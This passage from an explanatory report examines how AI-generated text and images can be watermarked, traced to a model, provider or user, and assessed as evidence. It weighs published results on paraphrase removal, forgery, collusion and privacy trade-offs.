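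Published results cannot fill this gap. Kazempourradi and colleagues note that the numbers are not comparable, because designers testing a new watermark usually choose the images, the watermark strength and the rival methods themselves. In their own benchmark, they gave every method the same files and fixed the rule for declaring a match before measuring robustness. An official test suite could do the same.

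The main objection is that companies would train their watermarks on the suite's edits and neglect others. If the official list included rotations of 5 and 10 degrees but no change of sampling rate, designers would have little reason to make watermarks that survive resampling. AudioSeal's streaming version shows the danger, since it survived MP3 compression but not conversion to telephone quality. Anyone who wanted to remove a mark could also read the list and choose an edit that isn't on it.

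A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing the kinds of edit and their ranges, but choosing new pictures, edit strengths and combinations for each round of testing. It could also report the worst result for each kind of edit, since an average can hide a complete failure on small rotations. Companies would still prepare for the listed kinds of edit, but the test is largely meant to make them do so for routine processing. The regulator would need to update the list when platforms or editing software change.

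A suite that rewarded marks only for surviving edits could also make them easier to forge. Zhang, Dong and colleagues found this side effect when they trained watermarks to be more robust. The suite should therefore also measure forgery and false matches.

A fixed list of test edits is poorly suited to deliberate removal, because an adversary looks for edits the list omits. The code encourages red-teaming exercises, in which experts search for new weaknesses. A regulator could require companies to commission these exercises and publish the findings, but not to reach a pass mark. A numerical pass mark would be meaningful for routine processing, because the edits are known and an outside laboratory can repeat them.

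## Tracing an output to its model, provider or user

The EU's basic marking duty covers only whether content came from an AI system. *Output tracing* links a text or picture to the model, provider or user that produced it. Tracing needs more reliable evidence than identifying AI content does, because there are more possible answers and a wrong one does more harm. Companies can trace many of their own outputs if nobody has edited them much, but no published test shows a watermark reliable enough to identify a person without other evidence.

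### Four aims

| Aim | Possible answers | Harm from a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Show that content is AI-made | Two | A genuine photograph gets an AI label |
| Name the model | Perhaps hundreds | The wrong company takes the blame |
| Find the output in a provider's records | Billions of stored outputs | Someone else's conversation becomes evidence |
| Name the user | Up to hundreds of millions | An innocent person faces an accusation |

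*PURA* (2026), which presents a text watermark, describes demand shifting from detecting AI-generated text to identifying who generated it, when, and with which model version. Companies want this information partly for internal audits, since employees can misuse a privately run model.

If only one company uses a particular watermark, finding it in an output identifies the company. Without a watermark, investigators can look for traces characteristic of a particular model. According to *Retrosynthesis of Synthetic Media for Explainable AI Provenance Forensics* (2026), this can work in some settings but often requires information about the model that outsiders lack. Even if investigators identify the model, they may not be able to identify the provider, because many companies can offer the same open model.

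Even a correct user name identifies only an account. Someone other than the account's owner may have used it, and the person who posted a picture may not be the person who generated it.

### A detector as a condition of release

*Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2023) proposed a law to make the first aim achievable. The law would bar an organisation from releasing a generative model to the public until it had demonstrated a reliable detector for the model's output, which the public could use for free. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are among the paper's authors.

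Knott and colleagues argue that detectors which only analyse content will get worse as models improve. A reliable detector therefore needs a generator built to support detection, which only the generator's developer can provide. The rule would cover the few organisations that build large models, not the many products based on them, because a detector for a model also works for those products. Each company could choose its own method, such as a watermark or a private log of everything its model produces. Knott and colleagues think logging deserves more attention.

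The proposal depends heavily on what "reliable" means. Knott and colleagues would require a detector to be reliable "in the current adversarial context" and leave acceptable error rates to whoever interprets the law. If a regulator required detectors to work on translated text, no text watermark would pass today. Many companies could pass if the requirement covered only unedited output, but their detectors would miss text that people had reworded. The EU's marking duty is similar but avoids this problem by requiring only what is technically feasible.

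### Searching stored outputs

*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) proposes a searchable log. The provider saves every output. When someone submits a text, software finds the most similar stored output and reports a match if the similarity passes a threshold. A paraphrase keeps most of the meaning, so it should still match the stored original. The proven limit on text detectors does not apply, because the search uses stored outputs rather than differences between human and AI writing.

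Krishna and colleagues stored 15 million passages that a language model wrote in the style of Project Gutenberg books, and another 15 million in the style of Wikipedia. They then paraphrased 2,000 passages and searched for the originals, with the threshold set to flag 1% of human-written texts.

| Stored passages | Book paraphrases found | Wikipedia paraphrases found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 98.3% | 90.0% |
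| 15 million | 97.3% | 80.4% |

A standard keyword search, which gives rare words more weight, worked better than a neural network that compared meanings. The search needed about 50 words to work well. With only 20, it found fewer than a quarter of paraphrases. In a smaller comparison on heavily paraphrased GPT-2 answers, the search detected 97.8% and a green-list watermark detected 55.8%.

Sadasivan and colleagues later tested the search against repeated paraphrasing. It still worked well after one round, but five rounds reduced its accuracy to close to 50%. A survey, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), points out that it is unclear whether the search failed to recognise the same meaning or the repeated paraphrasing changed the meaning. The earlier sports report, which ended up naming the wrong teams, shows that the meaning can change.

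Sadasivan and colleagues also found it easy to make the search return false matches. Some false matches would happen without deception. If a student asks a chatbot to correct the commas in an essay, the provider's records will contain a near-copy of the student's own work. Models also repeat famous texts such as the Gettysburg Address, so Krishna and colleagues suggest searching the model's training data as well. A match shows that the model produced the text at some point, but someone else may have written it first.

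### Ten billion stored outputs

If false matches were spread evenly over the 15 million passages, flagging 1% of human texts would mean about seven false matches per ten billion comparisons. But a popular service stores far more than 15 million outputs. Krishna and colleagues estimated from press reports in 2023 that ChatGPT had about two billion visits a month. At one output per visit, its records would reach ten billion in five months.

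By the *Np* formula, a false-match rate of one in a billion per comparison would then produce an average of ten false matches for every unrelated query. Reducing that average to 0.01 would require a rate of one in a trillion.

False matches are rare when the provider searches for unedited text, because a long passage almost never matches an unrelated one word for word. They become more likely when the provider loosens the threshold to catch paraphrases, especially on popular topics. If thousands of students ask a chatbot the same homework question, an essay that another student writes unaided may closely resemble one of the answers.

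Krishna and colleagues are more optimistic. They note that longer texts can differ in many more ways, and that the search lost little accuracy on the book passages as the records grew. They also suggest restricting the search to a period, such as the weeks in which students were working on an assignment. If the ten billion outputs were spread evenly over a year, a two-week limit would cut the average from ten false matches to about 0.4, which is still far above 0.01.

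Only a provider can test a search at this scale, which it could do by submitting human-written texts that its model has never processed. If 299 independent texts produced no match, the provider could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such texts would produce a false match.

### Payloads that identify users

A watermark can avoid the search by carrying a user number as its payload. A 16-bit payload has 65,536 possible values, so with 100 million users, about 1,500 would share each one. Giving each user a separate number takes 27 bits, which provide about 134 million values, plus any bits for error correction.

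With 27 bits, about three quarters of all values would belong to a real user. Software that decoded random bits from an unmarked text would name a user about three times in four. A single wrong bit in a marked text would usually turn one user's number into another's. A system that names users therefore needs error correction and a separate test of whether a watermark is present.

Longer payloads are harder to recover. Janas (2025), in *Lagrange Interpolation-Based Multi-Bit Watermark for Large Language Models*, recovered 98.6% of 16-bit payloads but only 85.9% of 32-bit ones. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *WeaveMark*, used a watermark with a separate signal for detecting its presence. They recovered 32-bit payloads from 89.8% of 200-token texts, compared with 20.8% for an earlier method. After 10% of the tokens were replaced, they still recovered 86.0% of 16-bit payloads, compared with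 30.7% for the earlier method.

Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk (2026), in *Look It Up*, report near-perfect recovery of 16 to 24 bits from 200 tokens. Their method converts each payload into a longer code and looks for the nearest code in a secret list. But 24 bits can distinguish only about 17 million users. The results were also weaker on very short texts from some models trained to follow instructions, the kind most chatbots use, because those models had less choice of wording.

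A provider could combine a short payload with a search of its records. A 16-bit payload would narrow the search from ten billion stored outputs to about 153,000. With a false-match rate of one in a billion, an unrelated query would produce about 0.00015 false matches on average. This calculation assumes the payload is unrelated to the content. The combined method would miss any output whose payload an edit had damaged.

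### Users who combine their copies

Personal marks create a new weakness because people who receive the same picture with different marks can combine their copies. If two of them average their copies, the bits on which their marks agree survive and the others become ambiguous. Two random 27-bit marks agree on 13 or 14 bits on average, so roughly 6,000 to 12,000 of 100 million users would match the surviving bits.

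*Collusion-resistant codes* are designed to identify people who combine copies. The best-known ones, Tardos codes, come with a mathematical guarantee, but their length grows in proportion to

*K*² log(*N*/ε),

where *K* is the number of people combining copies, *N* is the number of users and ε is the permitted chance of error. Doubling the size of the group therefore quadruples the length. For ten people among 100 million users and an error of 1%, the expression is about 2,300, which the code's designer must still multiply by a constant. By comparison, PixelSeal carries 256 bits. Nurlanov and colleagues add that the guarantee does not carry over directly to image watermarks, because it relies on strict rules about how colluders can change a code.

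The VectorMark watermark gives each user a direction in a 1,024-dimensional space instead of a string of bits. The directions are nearly perpendicular. When *K* users average their copies, the similarity between the combined mark and each of their directions is ideally 1/√*K*, or 0.32 for ten users, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The similarity to an unrelated user's direction stays close to zero and exceeds 0.148 only about once in a million comparisons.

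With a million registered users, VectorMark identified exactly the right people in 98.0% of trials with ten colluders, 52.1% with 15 and 0.7% with 20. It wrongly identified at least one innocent person in 1.1% of the trials with ten colluders. A platform might accept that error rate when deciding whom to investigate, but it is high for a direct accusation.

In the same study, bit-string watermarks of up to 100 bits never identified every member of a group of five. ChunkySeal, with 1,024 bits, identified exactly the right five people in up to 94.9% of trials and the right ten in 44.1%, so length explains part of VectorMark's advantage. One form of regeneration removed VectorMark completely but visibly changed the picture.

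Collusion mainly threatens files that many people receive, such as licensed photographs and confidential images. Two people who ask an AI model for a picture of a street market will usually get different images, and averaging them would produce a blur.

### What a found mark and a missing mark prove

Suppose a detector finds 80% of a company's marked texts and wrongly flags 0.1% of all others. A positive result multiplies the odds that the text came from the company's model by 0.8/0.001, or 800, and a negative result multiplies them by 0.2/0.999, or about 0.2. Starting from a probability of 50%, a positive result raises it to 99.9% and a negative result lowers it to 17%.

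Editing makes this difference larger. If replacing words with synonyms reduces the detection rate to 17%, as in OpenAI's test, finding a mark still raises the probability to 99.4%, but finding none lowers it only to 45%. A missing mark also doesn't show whether the text came from another company's model.

A search of stored outputs is a partial exception. If a long text is unedited and the provider's records are complete, finding no match is strong evidence that the provider's model did not write it. Krishna and colleagues suggest that a provider could use its records this way to defend itself in a lawsuit. This defense would not work if the provider had deleted the relevant records.

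The calculation for found marks assumes that nobody forges them. If forged marks appeared on 1% of unrelated texts, the factor of 800 would fall to about 73. Testers measure a detector's false-match rate on ordinary unmarked files, so the rate does not include this risk.

Forgery can also put the blame on a particular person. *CSGuard* (2026) describes how this can happen with image watermarks placed in a generator's starting noise. Someone with one marked picture can produce a different, harmful picture that carries the same user's mark, without access to the original model. *From Models to Services* (2026), an overview of AI services, notes that adversaries who can query a watermarked model may be able to forge or remove its mark.

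Better designs can make forgery much harder. *CHORD* (2026) tested forged marks against two watermarks for image generators. They passed the detector in 96.3% of attempts against an older watermark with a fixed rule, and in 2.0% against the paper's own design, whose rule changes with the content. *MetaSeal* (2025) uses cryptography to tie a watermark to its picture, so a mark copied to another picture should fail the check. The original picture must still pass after a crop or compression, so designers of such watermarks face the same choice of which edits to tolerate.

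### When metadata and watermark disagree

A picture's signed metadata can contradict its watermark. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) generated 500 pictures with Stable Diffusion and watermarked them with PixelSeal. They then attached valid C2PA metadata that described each picture as edited and did not mention AI. The C2PA standard does not require signers to disclose that a picture is AI-made.

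The public Content Credentials checker showed a sample picture as the work of a human editor, although the picture's watermark identified it as AI-made. The metadata and the watermark each passed their own check. When the same picture carried accurate metadata, the checker showed it as AI-generated. The checker reads only the metadata, and Nemecek and colleagues know of no deployed service that compares it with a watermark.

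One proposed joint check flags a picture if it has both an AI watermark and valid metadata that does not mention AI. It correctly sorted all 3,500 test images, including ones that were compressed, cropped slightly or processed to imitate a screenshot. At least 90% of the watermark's bits survived in every marked picture.

This perfect score depends on a strong watermark and mild edits. If an edit destroyed the watermark, only the misleading metadata would remain, and the joint check would find no contradiction. The researchers also signed the metadata with their own certificate, and the public checker warned that the issuer was unrecognised. A certificate from a recognised company would have avoided that warning.

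A contradiction between an image's watermark and its signed metadata does not show which one is wrong. Both may be accurate but incomplete, as when someone innocently opens an AI picture in an editing program that records only the latest changes. A forged watermark on a genuine signed photograph would produce the same contradiction. A newsroom should therefore investigate the contradiction rather than treat it as proof of a fake.

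### Text watermarks as evidence in court

*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) assessed three text watermarks against US standards for expert and digital evidence. Under the *Daubert* standard, federal judges consider whether a method is testable, has passed peer review, has a known error rate, follows established standards and is generally accepted. Tamim and Khan concluded that all three watermarks fully met the criteria for testability and peer review, but none fully met the other three.

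A small language model repeatedly paraphrased 30 short texts generated with each watermark. Paraphrases that strayed too far from the original meaning were discarded.

| Watermark | Unedited marked texts missed | Marks lost after paraphrase | Human-written texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary green list | 70% | 100 of 100 | 0 of 237 |
| Unigram | 83% | 41 of 41 | 0 of 237 |
| SynthID-Text, open-source version | 80% | 58 of 59 | 10 of 184 |

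The miss rates on unedited texts are high largely because the texts are only 50 tokens long. With half the vocabulary on the green list, a 50-token text needs 40 green tokens (80%) to reach the usual threshold, while a 200-token text needs 129 (64.5%). The EU code exempts texts this short. The paraphrase results also come from very few original texts. For example, the 100 paraphrases that lost their green-list marks came from only nine texts.

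Showing that a paraphrase removes a watermark does little to discredit the watermark found in the original text. Tamim and Khan imagine a defence lawyer destroying the prosecution's evidence with such a demonstration. It would show that the detector can miss AI text, but it would not explain how the watermark got into the original. The watermark loses its value as evidence if the detector often flags human writing or if people can forge the watermark.

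The most damaging result is that the SynthID-Text setup flagged 5.4% of the human-written texts, which the researchers had also paraphrased. It detected the watermark in only 20% of unedited watermarked texts, so a detection would raise the odds that a text was watermarked less than fourfold. A probability of 50%, for example, would rise to only about 79%. Tamim and Khan did not test Google's own system, which may perform better.

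Tamim and Khan also cite an earlier evaluation in which the same green-list watermark was detected in 86% of one model's texts and 33% of another's after the same attack. An expert witness would therefore need known error rates for the particular model, text length and type of editing in the case.

The scoring system lets points for qualities such as documentation and ease of testing offset poor detection, a weakness that regulators could easily repeat. Unigram earned 40 of 60 points and qualified as "conditionally" ready for court, even though it missed 83% of the texts carrying its watermark.

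### Whether partial tracing is worth having

Most uses of tracing do not require proof that would hold up in court. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* argues that a realistic goal is to make evasion harder, so that people can identify most content from popular models. It predicts that watermarks will be of limited use in high-stakes settings. Knott and colleagues also accept that people will find ways around each new detector, but think an imperfect one would still protect consumers.

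Many people who share AI content make no effort to hide its origin. The fake hospital picture of Senator McConnell still carried Google's watermark when fact-checkers examined it. Tracing also adds work for those who do want to hide it, since they have to edit each item and check the result. For text, this work is small and shrinking because software can paraphrase thousands of posts automatically. Pictures may take more work if the edits cause visible damage.

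Partial detection can also support estimates about large collections. If a detector flags a share *s* of posts, has a detection rate *d* and a false-match rate *f*, the estimated share of marked AI posts is

(*s* − *f*)/(*d* − *f*).

Suppose a detector flags 12.8% of 100,000 posts, with a detection rate of 60% and a false-match rate of 1%. The estimated share of posts from the source being traced is then 20%, although nobody can tell which posts make up that share. But if editing has reduced the true detection rate to 30%, the correct estimate is 41%. Researchers therefore need to measure the detection rate on posts as people actually edit them, not on unedited output.

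The main objection to tracing is that it burdens honest users while missing those determined to evade it. Suppose 950 people post AI text without disguising it and 50 others reword theirs heavily to avoid detection. If a detector flags 90% of the first group and 5% of the second, it would flag about 858 people, only two or three of whom had tried to evade it.

The case for partial tracing is much stronger for labels and statistics than for identifying users. Flagging the 855 people who hid nothing is a success for a platform that wants to label AI content. But if the platform wants to identify deceivers, it has missed nearly all of them and collected information about hundreds of people who deceived nobody.

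### Privacy

Stored outputs can reveal private details about users, because people ask chatbots about their health, work and relationships. Even a search tool that answers only yes or no lets someone test whether a particular text is in the records. Krishna and colleagues suggest limiting the tool to trusted users, such as teachers, and restricting the number of searches. These limits would conflict with the public access that Knott and colleagues want.

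Deletion requests also create a conflict, because a user could escape the search by having an output deleted. Krishna and colleagues argue that detecting AI text may justify temporarily overriding such requests under European data protection law, but this is their own reading of the law's exceptions.

Singhi and colleagues propose storing encrypted fingerprints of generated pictures instead of the pictures themselves. Software compares an encrypted query with the encrypted registry, and several organisations must cooperate to decrypt the result, so no single company could read the registry or see what people searched for. Encryption does not make a cropped picture any easier to match to its fingerprint.

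A watermark that identifies users can put them at risk, because the identifier travels with the content. If a dissident used an AI model to translate a leaflet, anyone who could read the payload and obtain the list of users could identify them. A provider could reduce this risk by using random numbers as identifiers and deleting the list after a fixed period. Anthropic's text watermark avoids the risk by not identifying the user.

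### Open models and signed recordings

Every method that relies on a provider's records or watermark fails without a cooperating provider. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer leaves no record with its developer, and can often turn off a watermark added while the model writes. Singhi and colleagues note that developers can build a watermark into an image model itself, but giving each of millions of customers a different mark would require a separate set of model weights for each one.

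Knott and colleagues hope to reach many open models through the few well-known ones that most are modified from, whose licences could require later developers to keep the detection mechanism. They accept that state-sponsored groups and other bad actors would ignore such terms, and they would leave those cases to ordinary police work. Coverage is incomplete even among ordinary products, since Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey in which only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarks.

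Another approach is to authenticate real recordings. Leica, Nikon and Sony have added C2PA support to cameras, letting the cameras sign photographs at capture. A photojournalist wants to keep this signature, whereas someone spreading a fake wants to remove its watermark. Signing also works regardless of which AI models exist.

Most genuine recordings have no signature, and many platforms remove signed metadata. If viewers came to distrust unsigned material, they might dismiss a real video of police violence that a bystander filmed on an old phone. A signature also doesn't rule out that the camera was pointed at a screen. Text has no equivalent, because a signature on an essay can show who submitted it but not who wrote it.
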